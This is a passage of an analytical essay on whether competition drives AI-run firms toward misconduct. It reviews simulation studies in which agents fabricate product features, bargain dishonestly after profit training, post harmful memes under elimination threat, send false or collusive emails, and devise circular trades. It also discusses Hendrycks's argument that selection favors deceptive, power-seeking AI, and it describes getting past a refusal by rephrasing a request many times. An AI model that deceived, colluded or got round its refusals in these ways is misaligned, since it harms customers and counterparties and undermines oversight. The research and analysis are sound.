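In the simulation most like the shoemakers' town, AI agents sell answers to arithmetic problems. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up markets of 20 agents that all ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of play money. In each of 25 rounds, it had to solve a problem such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and it earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents also paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

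When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the researchers replaced it. They picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation. The new agent started with the rewritten prompt and 1,000 units. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had information about how the market paid, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

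In the first round the average agent wrote 309 tokens, so it lost 209 units. At that rate it would go bankrupt in its fifth round. By the last round the average had fallen to 160 tokens, and the share of correct answers had dropped from 37% to 10%. In eight of the ten runs, every prompt still in use descended from the same one of the original 20. The later prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory".

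Wrong answers became common because writing cost money, and the model calculates less accurately when it doesn't write out its steps. The market did not reward the wrong answers themselves. The agents were therefore like Alchian's travelers, who did not know where the gas was.

The same process improved the answers when customers penalized mistakes. In a second market, tokens were free and a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a third market, the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy rose to 67%. That rise was not statistically clear, but it suggests that rewriting the prompts may tend to improve them. If so, the charge for tokens more than reversed that tendency.

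This is good evidence that the exit channel can work on AI agents even when none of them intends to cut corners. It is weaker evidence about competition, because the price stayed at 100 units however cheaply the other agents worked, so one agent's saving never reduced another's income. The agents struggled to break even because the researchers had set the price too low, much as the government's scheme put financial pressure on India's ration shops. Even at 160 tokens, the average agent lost 60 units a round. A wrong answer is also a case of poor quality rather than a practice that society condemns.

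Pilgrim and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid against one another for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

### Training on what sells

A firm can also change its agents by training them on whatever worked. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small language models, Llama and Qwen. For each of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon, a model wrote two sales pitches, and 20 simulated customers, all played by another model, chose between them. One training method used only the winning pitches, and the other also taught the model to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou repeated the experiment with election candidates' statements and with social media posts about the news.

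Misconduct here mainly meant making things up. Another model compared each text with its source and flagged false claims. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The table shows the percentage of texts with false claims.

| Model and task | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
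|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, elections | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. When Llama trained only on winning pitches, its sales rose by 6.3 points and its deceptive marketing by 5.7%. When it also learned from comments, sales rose by 5.9 points and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. The election figures come from different models: the 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, and the 22.3% rise in disinformation is Qwen's. The social media figures come from the same model and training method. Nobody bought anything in the sales test, so the increase in "sales"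 is how far above 50% the trained model's share of choices rose when simulated customers compared its pitches with the untrained model's.

The relative increases make small changes look large. Llama's 14.0% increase is about three more false pitches per thousand. Qwen's largest increase in false sales claims, 57%, is about five more per thousand, and it came with almost no gain in customers. On social media, Qwen's false posts nearly tripled, which is substantial in absolute terms too, while Llama's became less common. El and Zou also tested a simulated audience described by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography. False sales claims still rose, by an average of 18%, but election disinformation did not change on average.

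Lying probably didn't help much. Only 2.6% of Llama's pitches were false. If all of those won, and half would have won anyway, lying added 1.3 percentage points to Llama's win rate, out of a gain of about 6. Unless the checking model missed a great many false claims, most of the gain came from better salesmanship. The salesmanship did improve, since human readers preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

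Training on profit had a clearer effect on honesty in bargaining. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents haggled over groceries and household goods. If a seller can get $1 for a bag of rice elsewhere and the buyer would otherwise pay $2, any price in between leaves both better off. The agents exchanged offers and messages for up to six rounds, and another model scored their honesty about their own limits, with 0 for outright lies, 2 for keeping quiet without misleading anyone, and 4 for complete helpfulness.

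Five untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew both limits and the other side knew only its own. They mostly made misleading but technically true statements, which earned them nothing. The better-informed agent consistently got less than half of the gain from the trade, although game theory predicts it would get most of it. A better-informed Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller, for instance, got 29%.

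The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, and rewarded it only for its own share of the gain. As a buyer, it captured over a third more of the available gain than before, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. As a seller, its honesty score fell by up to 0.72, and with one training method the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by agreeing. When the same model trained in both roles at once, the two sides closed fewer deals and together lost up to 14% of the available gain.

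Dishonesty and profit rose together, but the lies may not have produced the profit. In a conversation that Miceli-Barone and colleagues reproduce, the trained model's messages are as bland as the untrained model's, but the two differ in how extreme their offers are. The experiment also had no rival sellers. The pressure came entirely from the reward, so the experiment shows how pursuing profit can change a model's behavior even without competition.

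### The threat of elimination

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) threatened agents with removal instead of training them. Each agent read about a real news event, chose a meme about it and posted it to an online community to earn points called karma. Some memes were harmful, meaning they used slurs, mocked a disability or ethnicity, invented facts about a public figure or advocated harm. The instructions included a warning that the platform might remove such memes.

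In the survival version, an agent had to reach 50,000 karma or leave the simulation. Without this threat, the models already chose harmful memes 26% to 79% of the time. All ten chose them more often under the threat, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1, for example, went from 39% to 61%.

A follow-up with three of the models varied the parts of the threat separately. A calmly worded elimination rule raised the share of harmful choices from about 30% to 39%, although the true increase could be from 1 to 17 percentage points. Telling the agents to pursue karma aggressively did not raise it, and neither did threatening language or a higher target without the elimination rule.

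This looks like the exit channel, except that the harmful memes did not pay. Let *b* be a meme's basic popularity. In the right community, a funny and harmless meme earned 6*b*. A harmful one also earned 6*b* if it stayed up, but the platform removed 30% of harmful memes and charged a penalty of 4*b* for each. On average, a harmful meme therefore earned:

0.7 × 6*b* − 0.3 × 4*b* = 3*b*

Harmful memes were slightly more popular (an average *b* of 850 against 757), but not nearly enough to make up the difference. In all 98 of the study's events, the best harmful meme was a worse choice than the best harmless one.

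They also ran a tournament in which all ten models competed and could see one another's karma. The three that chose harmful memes least often (22% to 23% of the time) took the first three places, and the two that chose them most often (around 90%) came last. Those two were small models that also understood the news events relatively poorly, so harmful posts may not be the only reason they lost. Comparing each agent's harmful posts with its own harmless ones is a better test. Nine of the ten agents would have finished with more karma if each harmful post had earned that agent's average for funny, harmless posts.

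A shoemaker copies her rivals because refusing costs her money, but in MemeEconomy refusing to use harmful memes was the profitable choice, so rivals' conduct gave an agent no reason to follow them. Imitation also can't explain the 14.8-point increase, which comes from runs with a single agent. In the tournament, agents that were behind chose harmful memes about as often as those ahead. The models behaved as though offensive content sells, and the threat pushed them further toward it. When three of them advised a client instead of playing for themselves, they recommended harmful memes even more often, which also suggests that they misjudged what was profitable.

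Posting harmful memes was a poor bet even for a desperate agent, which can have good reason to take a bet that loses on average. At average popularity, a harmful meme that stayed up earned about 560 karma more than a harmless one, while a removal left the agent about 7,900 karma worse off. An agent would need about 14 successful harmful posts to make up for one removal, and the platform removed almost one in three harmful posts.

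Penalties did not correct the mistake. Agents chose harmful memes 63% of the time just after a removal and 35% of the time after a round without one. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the agents that post the most harmful memes also have the most memes removed. In a more convincing test, Sakib and colleagues raised the chance of removal from 30% to 50% and told the agents about it, but harmful choices did not fall. Selection would probably have reduced harmful posting if they had replaced the poorest agents with copies of the richest, as in the arithmetic market.

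### AI shopkeepers with rivals

Early trials of AI shopkeepers showed more incompetence than misconduct. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) gave one agent a simulated vending machine to run. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept track of its stock and reordered the bestsellers. In its shortest run, it failed to stock the machine, looked for a support team that did not exist and announced that the business was closing. In 2025, Anthropic's Project Vend put Claude in charge of a small real shop in its office. The shop lost money, partly because Claude gave discounts too readily.

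A later version, Vending-Bench Arena, adds rivals. Usually, four agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They set their own prices, serve the same customers and can email one another. Each starts with $500 and shuts down if it fails to pay a $2 daily fee for ten days in a row. The instructions tell agents to run a profitable business. They neither encourage nor forbid deception.

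*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents from 13 models. It counted an email as misconduct if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to limit competition for customers. Misconduct made up 12.6% of the emails and occurred in all 20 simulated years. About a fifth of the misconduct emails involved collusion. In one, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent suggested that a rival join several others in charging $3.00 for water.

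About two-thirds of the offending emails contained false claims, many of them about payments or deliveries that had not happened as described. Some of these claims may have been honest errors. The agents could have checked every false claim about a payment against their bank records, and in most cases they had looked at those records within the previous day. The researchers had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 of the false claims, and found no explicit intention to deceive in any of them. But they did find knowing misrepresentation behind 69 other emails that had looked innocent.

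An agent was more likely to send such an email if the same rival had recently sent it one. The odds were 65% higher, which would raise a 12.6% chance to about 19%. The link remained when Li and colleagues compared each agent with its own usual conduct, so it isn't only because some agents misbehave more than others. This is the closest thing in these experiments to misconduct spreading from one competitor to another, although the researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

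Agents that were short of stock also sent more of these emails, but that result weakened when other models classified them. Falling revenue made no clear difference. Only 196 emails came from agents with enough sales history to test this, so the study provides little evidence on whether lost income worsens an agent's conduct. Misconduct became less common as the year went on, although the researchers had expected the reverse.

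It is also unclear whether the offending emails increased the models' earnings. Twelve of the models had run a vending machine alone, earning an average of $3,076, compared with $1,447 in the Arena. Li and colleagues do not attribute the difference to misconduct, and models that earned more alone were neither more nor less likely to send offending emails.

*CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation from Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, has six agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 days. When the agents were under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that inflated its revenue or net income. In a circular trade, a firm sells goods to a partner and later gets them back, so its books show business that has no real purpose. Shleifer's technology companies inflated their earnings by other means, but with much the same aim. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to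 be a partner in these trades, so whether an agent could carry one out depended on which models the other firms used. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned by far the most money in the simulation.

### When lying wins customers

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that false product claims won customers, unlike harmful memes, which lost money. In the experiment, agents wrote listings for products from real brands' catalogs. The researchers showed each agent only some of a product's features, along with its rivals' listings, and counted any added feature as a fabrication if the full catalog record did not support it. Agents with distinctive products fabricated very little. Fabrication rose sharply when many sellers offered nearly the same product, because an invented feature was one of the few ways to stand out.

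Under this pressure, agents fabricated between 63% and 80% of the features they added, depending on the model, even though their instructions told them to be honest. The pressure came partly from the instructions, since some versions told agents to win at all costs. Stricter wording did little to reduce fabrication. A warning that lying would damage the seller's reputation reduced it in two of the four models, but those two still fabricated more than 40% of the features they added.

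When AI shoppers chose between an honest listing and one with a single invented feature, the model least likely to pick the false listing still did so 80% of the time, and the others did so almost every time. The shoppers could not check the feature, as with any credence attribute, so inventing it cost the seller nothing at the time of the sale.

Yang and colleagues then designed a penalty for a platform that sees only customers' complaints. A seller lost reputation, and with it sales, if it drew complaints above the normal level of mistaken ones. The penalty barely changed what the agents wrote until the researchers also sent a short note to any agent whose score fell. The note told the agent to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider its recent changes, but did not mention honesty. When agents received the note and kept it in memory, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points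 in the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

The deterrence condition assumes that owners know what misconduct costs them. These agents were losing sales because they lied, but did not make the connection unprompted. A generic note that arrived at the same times had almost no effect, so a chance to stop and think was not enough.

### What invented payoffs can establish

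Whether misconduct is profitable in a simulation depends on settings the researchers chose. MemeEconomy's harmful memes lost money because the platform removed 30% of them. If it had removed fewer than about 9%, they would have been competitive with the harmless ones in a typical event. By comparison, New York's garages ran a much smaller risk of losing their licenses. The arithmetic market drove out accurate agents because its customers paid full price for wrong answers, whereas customers who checked the answers would soon have stopped paying.

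For this reason, a simulation can't estimate how often AI-run firms will behave badly. The models are also changing quickly, and several of these experiments used small or already outdated ones. Simulations are good for showing how a given model responds when one rule changes, because researchers can rerun the market with everything else the same. Sakib and colleagues did this to separate the effect of the elimination rule from that of the threatening language. Experiments can also disprove general claims. The results with product listings, for example, show that telling an agent to be honest isn't always enough.

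In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that a realistic society of agents needs individual goals, shared rules, autonomy and a large population that interacts over a long time. They find that existing simulations have only some of these, and that the economic ones tend to be small and tightly constrained. The number of agents and how long they interact matter a good deal for a theory about how practices spread through an industry.

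None of these experiments tested whether agents would cut costs unethically to undercut rivals, the choice the shoemakers faced. The arithmetic agents could cut costs but had no way to undercut one another. The vending agents did, but the researchers studied their emails rather than how they cut costs. A closer test would let agents set their own prices, offer each of them a cheaper supplier that employs children, and vary only the number of rivals.

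## Which assumptions hold for firms run by AI

Until researchers run that test, the theory's assumptions are the best guide to how AI-run firms would respond to competition. As the table shows, some of these assumptions fit AI managers better than human ones, and others fit worse.

| Assumption | Does it hold for AI-run firms? | Likely effect on misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| People who earn less spend less on ethics | Only for the human owners | Less |
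| Firms that can't cover their costs close | Yes, and perhaps sooner | More |
| At least one rival will adopt the practice | Unknown | Less if most firms share a few careful models |
| Scruples hold managers back | Depends on training | Either way |
| Growth raises ordinary people's incomes | Unknown | More if it stops doing so |
| Customers reward good conduct | Unknown | Less if buying agents check suppliers, more if they compare only prices |
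| Penalties deter | Only through owners or training | Less if records make detection likelier, more if firms have nothing to lose |

### Managers without a household

Suppose one of the ten shoemakers hands her workshop over to an AI agent when the price has fallen to $20.20 and adult labor brings in only $2,000 a year. The agent has no family to feed, and its conduct depends on its training and instructions, which don't change when the price of shoes falls.

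The income channel therefore works only through the owner, and probably less strongly than before. She no longer has to work in the workshop, so she can earn a living elsewhere and treat the $2,000 as a small return on an investment. If she owns shares in hundreds of firms, a price war among shoemakers hardly affects what she can afford.

Delegation can also weaken a firm's scruples. An owner who runs her own workshop sees the children working there, while one who only reads a monthly profit figure may never learn about them. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a firm's scruples can be those of its manager, its shareholders or a mixture of the two. An AI agent that replaces the manager brings whatever scruples the developer trained into it and the owner wrote in its instructions. If the owner wrote only "maximize profit" and the training doesn't make up for that, the firm loses any restraint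 the manager's scruples provided.

Some agents also behave as if they had something to lose. Agents in the meme simulation made worse choices when threatened with elimination, although falling revenue had no clear effect on the vending agents. The income channel is probably weaker in AI-run firms, but pressure may still affect an AI manager.

### Selection without motives

The exit channel does not depend on anyone's motives, so it applies to AI-run firms as much as to others. It may also act faster among AI-run firms. A firm that saves money through misconduct can take its rivals' customers only as quickly as it can grow, and an ordinary firm needs time to find and train managers. A firm that starts with 1% of a market would take over the whole market in just under seven years if it doubled in size every year, or in just under seven months if it doubled every month.

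Copying an AI manager takes very little time, so a business such as online bookkeeping could conceivably double in size every month. Where growth is that fast, scrupulous firms may close long before rising incomes or a prosecution can help them. A shoe firm would grow more slowly because it would still need workshops, leather and workers.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies similar reasoning to the AI systems themselves. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that later individuals resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions, because companies will give their agents different goals and limits, base new agents on old ones, and imitate successful competitors. He expects this process to favor agents that deceive people and seek power, even if nobody wants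 such agents.

Part of Hendrycks's argument resembles Adams's story of the tenth manufacturer. In his example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law. A less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught, or to risk getting caught if the fines do not exceed the profits. Hendrycks expects the second agent to do better in general, even if it seldom breaks the law, because it has more options.

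Having more options helps an agent only if it chooses well among them. The agents in the meme simulation were free to post harmful memes and mostly lost karma when they did. The second company's instruction also restates the deterrence condition, so both agents obey if the expected fine is large enough. The advantage Hendrycks describes is therefore only as large as the gaps in enforcement, although evidence on bribery and emissions tests suggests these gaps can be large.

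The main published objection comes from Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?* They regard the three conditions as a bare minimum. Selection in nature is blind, but AI developers can roughly predict what a change will do, borrow ideas from competitors, redesign a system from scratch and refuse to release one that seems deceitful. AI development is therefore closer to breeding domestic animals, a process that can make animals docile. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and sycophantic rather than selfish.

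These objections are weaker against the theory about firms, which does not depend on AI being selfish. A submissive AI manager does what its owner wants, and the owner may want cheap labor. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since breeders have also produced vicious dogs.

An owner could even select for misconduct by accident. Suppose she opens 20 online shops with slightly different instructions, and each month replaces the least profitable ones with copies of the best. If false product claims increase sales, she will end up with shops that make them, whether or not she knows why they succeed. Something like this happened in the arithmetic market, where selection for short answers also produced wrong ones. Pilgrim and colleagues think the result resembles the selfish behavior Hendrycks describes, although no agent was pursuing its own interest.

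Boudry and Friederich also point out that competition has not made every risky technology more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become safer too. But airline passengers risk their own lives in a crash, whereas people who buy cheap shoes do not work in the workshops that make them. Boudry and Friederich also partly credit regulation and liability for the safety gains, and acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate because it has so many uses.

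The debate continued in 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Boudry replied that AI was still domesticated and not yet a Darwinian threat, and they answered that the threat was too serious to leave to intuition. Boudry agrees with them, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that selection works in software just as it does in living things. They disagree about how firmly people will control which AI systems get copied.

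### Many firms and few models

Misconduct spreads only if at least one firm tries it. If all ten shoemakers use the same AI model to run their workshops, and the model refuses to employ children, nobody undercuts the others. The refusal works like the law the Staffordshire potters wanted, except that the owners don't have to agree on anything. Hendrycks describes such a future, in which one well-meaning company supplies nearly all advanced AI and its researchers' intentions shape how the AI behaves, but he considers it highly improbable.

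One reason for doubt is that the same model can behave differently under different instructions. An owner could also use the model only to set prices and manage stock, where it has nothing to refuse, and hire the children herself.

Another shoemaker might choose a model that refuses less, or download a model and retrain it until it stops refusing. The shared refusal lasts only while the better management of the models that refuse is worth more than the misconduct saves. Suppose the best model saves $3 a pair through better management but refuses to hire children, so a pair costs $17 instead of $20. A weaker model that saves only $1.50 through management but hires children, which saves another $2, brings the cost down to $16.50 and undercuts the best model. If the weaker model's management saves only 50 cents, a pair costs $17.50, which is more than with the best model.

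However, if firms share a model that wrongly classifies a practice as harmless, they may all adopt the practice at once, leaving no honest rival for comparison. Good results in individual tests also don't establish how the model will behave in a market. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that groups of agents can develop strong collective biases even when the individual agents are unbiased.

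### Developers that compete on safety

The developers who train the models also compete, and caution costs them money. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs. A developer that skips such monitoring has an advantage much like the shoemaker's $2 a pair.

Some developers have planned for this situation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, covers the case in which a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own safeguards in the same area, on three conditions:

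- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim

The last condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The clause relies on a cautious version of the replacement excuse, that one company's restraint achieves less if the danger exists anyway. Two developers with this clause could not lower each other's safety standards, because neither could move first. But a careless third developer could lead both to lower their standards to just above its own. The clause covers severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, rather than bribery or child labor, so it is better evidence of how developers respond to pressure than of how their models would run a shop.

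OpenAI was still using the framework in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and on September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied its thresholds to a new model. By then the company had begun the rewrite that Constantin reported, and in late September it was still working on a framework for its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. These changes may remove the clause about rivals. The clause is also only one company's policy, while METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies.

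OpenAI has asked for rules that would bind its competitors as well as itself. It supports mandatory national safety requirements, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes pacing AI development through collective action among developers and government intervention. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's reason, which is that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models, which it said hurt its competitive position.

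The Staffordshire potters made the same case, and OpenAI's version deserves the same mixture of credit and suspicion.

### Firm rules and case-by-case judgment

Developers can train a model to refuse certain acts outright or to weigh the harm in each case. This choice resembles Thanassoulis's distinction between a fixed moral cost and one that grows with the harm.

The financial adviser with a fixed moral cost of $5,000 could gain $16 from each client she cheated, so she cheats once she has more than about 312 clients. An AI agent could advise 100,000 clients and gain $1.6 million by cheating them, so a moral cost of $5,000 would not deter it.

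Unlike human distress, a trained refusal need not yield to higher pay. A model that reliably refuses to sell unnecessary insurance will do so whether it serves one client or 100,000. But reliability is hard to achieve. If a model refuses 99 times out of 100, and each response is independent of the others, an owner who rephrases the request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one yes. The attempts may cost her only a few dollars. If she can then reuse the wording that worked, the refusal no longer protects any of the clients.

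A model that weighs harm has no such sharp threshold. It has a reason to hold back at every step, and that reason gets stronger as the harm increases. But its owner can argue that her rivals already employ children, so refusing would change nothing, or that the families would go hungry without the wages. These claims are sometimes true, so the model should take them seriously and investigate them, which is hard if the owner controls what it sees. A model that follows a strict rule would not be swayed by the argument about rivals, even when that argument is sound.

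The experiment with product listings showed that a rule in the instructions may not be enough. A rule that the developer builds in through training might hold better under competitive pressure, but the experiment did not compare the two, and it is unknown which works better.

### Who receives the growth

Automation could end child labor, one of the practices Shleifer described, even if employers have no moral objection to it. A firm that can make a pair of shoes by machine for $15 saves nothing by employing children to make it for $18. But the machine also competes with the children's parents for work, which could lower their income. Rising incomes reduced child labor in Vietnam because poor families shared in them. People also need an income to pay for ethical products or inspectors.

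*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could break this connection. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending about 70%. People have money to spend mainly because employers need their work. If AI replaces most of that work, wages will fall as a share of the economy, and so will people's power as consumers, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. Strikes lose their force when an employer can replace the strikers with AI, and an industry that people refuse to work for can use AI agents instead.

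Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people remain prosperous because they own capital or receive payments from the state, but most economic activity no longer serves them. Suppose a fifth of consumers will pay extra for ethical products. If consumer spending fell from 70% of the economy to 35%, these shoppers' purchases would fall from 14% of the economy to 7%. They could still protect the workshops they buy from, but they would have less influence over firms that sell to other AI-run firms. In the more severe outcome, people cannot afford necessities such as land and energy, let alone ethical premiums.

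Citizens' political influence may decline for a similar reason. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them. Higher incomes would then not bring the better enforcement that Shleifer expected from growth.

The argument relies on competition much as Shleifer's does. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose to firms that hand more decisions to AI. That follows only if oversight costs more than the mistakes it prevents. An airline that dismissed its safety inspectors would save on wages but might not save money overall.

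*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. These may conflict. If households lose their wages, they buy less, and firms may have less money to spend on AI, unless AI-run firms become one another's main customers. Voters could also demand redistribution while they still have the power to get it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the stable share of wages, which shows that earlier machines did not cause such a loss of wages, but they give a reason to think AI will be different, since it may compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work.

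### Buying agents and prices

AI could help the customers who still have money to spend. A shopper might need hours to find out who made her shoes, which is too long for a $21 purchase. An AI agent that shops for her could compare inspection reports, customs records and workers' complaints for a few cents, and many customers' agents could share the result. If this worked, customers could learn about the labor behind a pair of shoes before buying them, and a workshop that employs adults could collect the $2 premium without an expensive label.

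But an agent can only check records that exist. A workshop that secretly hires children may leave none, and rivals' agents can write false claims as easily as buyers' agents can read them. In the listings experiment, AI shoppers nearly always preferred a product whose listing included an invented feature.

The customer also has to care about a firm's conduct. An agent told only to find the cheapest shoes in a customer's size will switch shops to save a cent. If most customers give such instructions, buying agents will intensify competition, which will strengthen the exit channel and leave owners less rent to spend on good conduct. The same problem will arise on a larger scale if AI increasingly chooses companies' suppliers, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

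### Fines and law-following AI

An AI-run firm can keep a complete record of its decisions, including the suppliers it considered and its reasons for choosing one. In the vending simulation, such records showed that emails that had looked innocent were knowingly misleading. Suppose the law required workshops to keep these records, and inspectors using their own AI tools raised the chance of detecting child labor from 5% to 50%. The fine needed to deter a workshop from using child labor to save $20,000 would drop from $400,000 to $40,000, which a shoemaker with $50,000 could pay. Without a legal requirement, an owner with something to hide would not keep the records.

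The penalty still has to affect whoever makes the decision. A fine takes nothing from an AI manager, and a court can't imprison it. The AI manager changes its behavior only if its training or instructions give it a reason to avoid fines, or if its owner changes the instructions after paying one. Owners can also limit what they stand to lose. An owner of 20 AI-run shops could register each as a separate company with $1,000 in assets, and a court would then struggle to collect more than $1,000 for each offense. She could also say, perhaps truthfully, that she never knew what the AI managers were doing.

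In *Law-Following AI*, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct approach, which is to place legal duties on AI agents themselves, much as the law already does with corporations. They argue that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. The requirement would cover a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and would matter most in high-stakes settings such as government. Earlier scholars imagined translating a few laws into computer code, but current models can read the laws themselves.

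The main advantage of using AI agents that refuse to break the law is that they comply even when detection is unlikely, whereas a shoemaker who faces a 5% chance of being caught may decide to break it. Regulators would also have fewer targets to inspect, since testing a few widely used models could affect thousands of firms.

By Hendrycks's argument, owners who care only about profit would avoid law-following agents if they could, because such agents may earn less than those that break the law when doing so is likely to pay off. A government would therefore have to require law-following agents of every competitor and find the firms that used something else. The proposal also covers only illegal conduct. India's 1986 ban on child labor exempted family workshops, for example, so a law-following agent could still have hired children there. And when competitors operate in different countries,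 law-following agents may face much weaker rules in one country than in another.

### The case for trainable values

The most hopeful argument about AI-run firms starts from Dewatripont and Tirole's irrelevance result. If conduct depends on managers' scruples rather than on the intensity of competition, being able to choose those scruples helps. A developer can change a model's values and install them in ten workshops at once, which is much easier than changing the scruples of ten human shoemakers.

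AI managers may fit the assumptions behind the result better than people do. One assumption is that a manager values an extra dollar equally whether rich or poor. This is doubtful for someone with a family to support, but reasonable for software without expenses. Developers and regulators can also test an AI model in thousands of simulated dilemmas before anyone puts it in charge, which no employer can do with a human applicant.

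Shared values would even ease the break-even constraint. In the earlier example, the product cost $10 a unit plus whatever the firm spent on its workers, and the more scrupulous owner wanted to spend $1 a unit on them. If every firm's AI manager had her values, each firm's cost would be $11 a unit. Competition could then push the price down to $11 without driving any firm out of business or making it treat its workers worse, because no firm would be less scrupulous than the rest.

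This argument requires only that good values be widespread and stable among AI managers. But owners choose the managers. If one firm's manager values a dollar's worth of good at only 25 cents, the firm spends about 6 cents a unit, which brings its unit cost to $10.06. In an intensely competitive market where customers don't reward good treatment, the price can fall close to that cost, and the other firms have to lower their standards or close. Their managers may still have good values but, like Adams's nine manufacturers, can't afford to act on them.

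Training can also make values worse. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded a small model only for its share of the gains from bargaining, the model became less honest. An owner who can retrain an AI manager, or replace it with one that someone else has retrained, can weaken its scruples far more easily than a human manager's. Whether trainable values improve conduct therefore depends on who may change them after the developer has finished, and on whether firms that weaken them can get models as capable as their rivals'.
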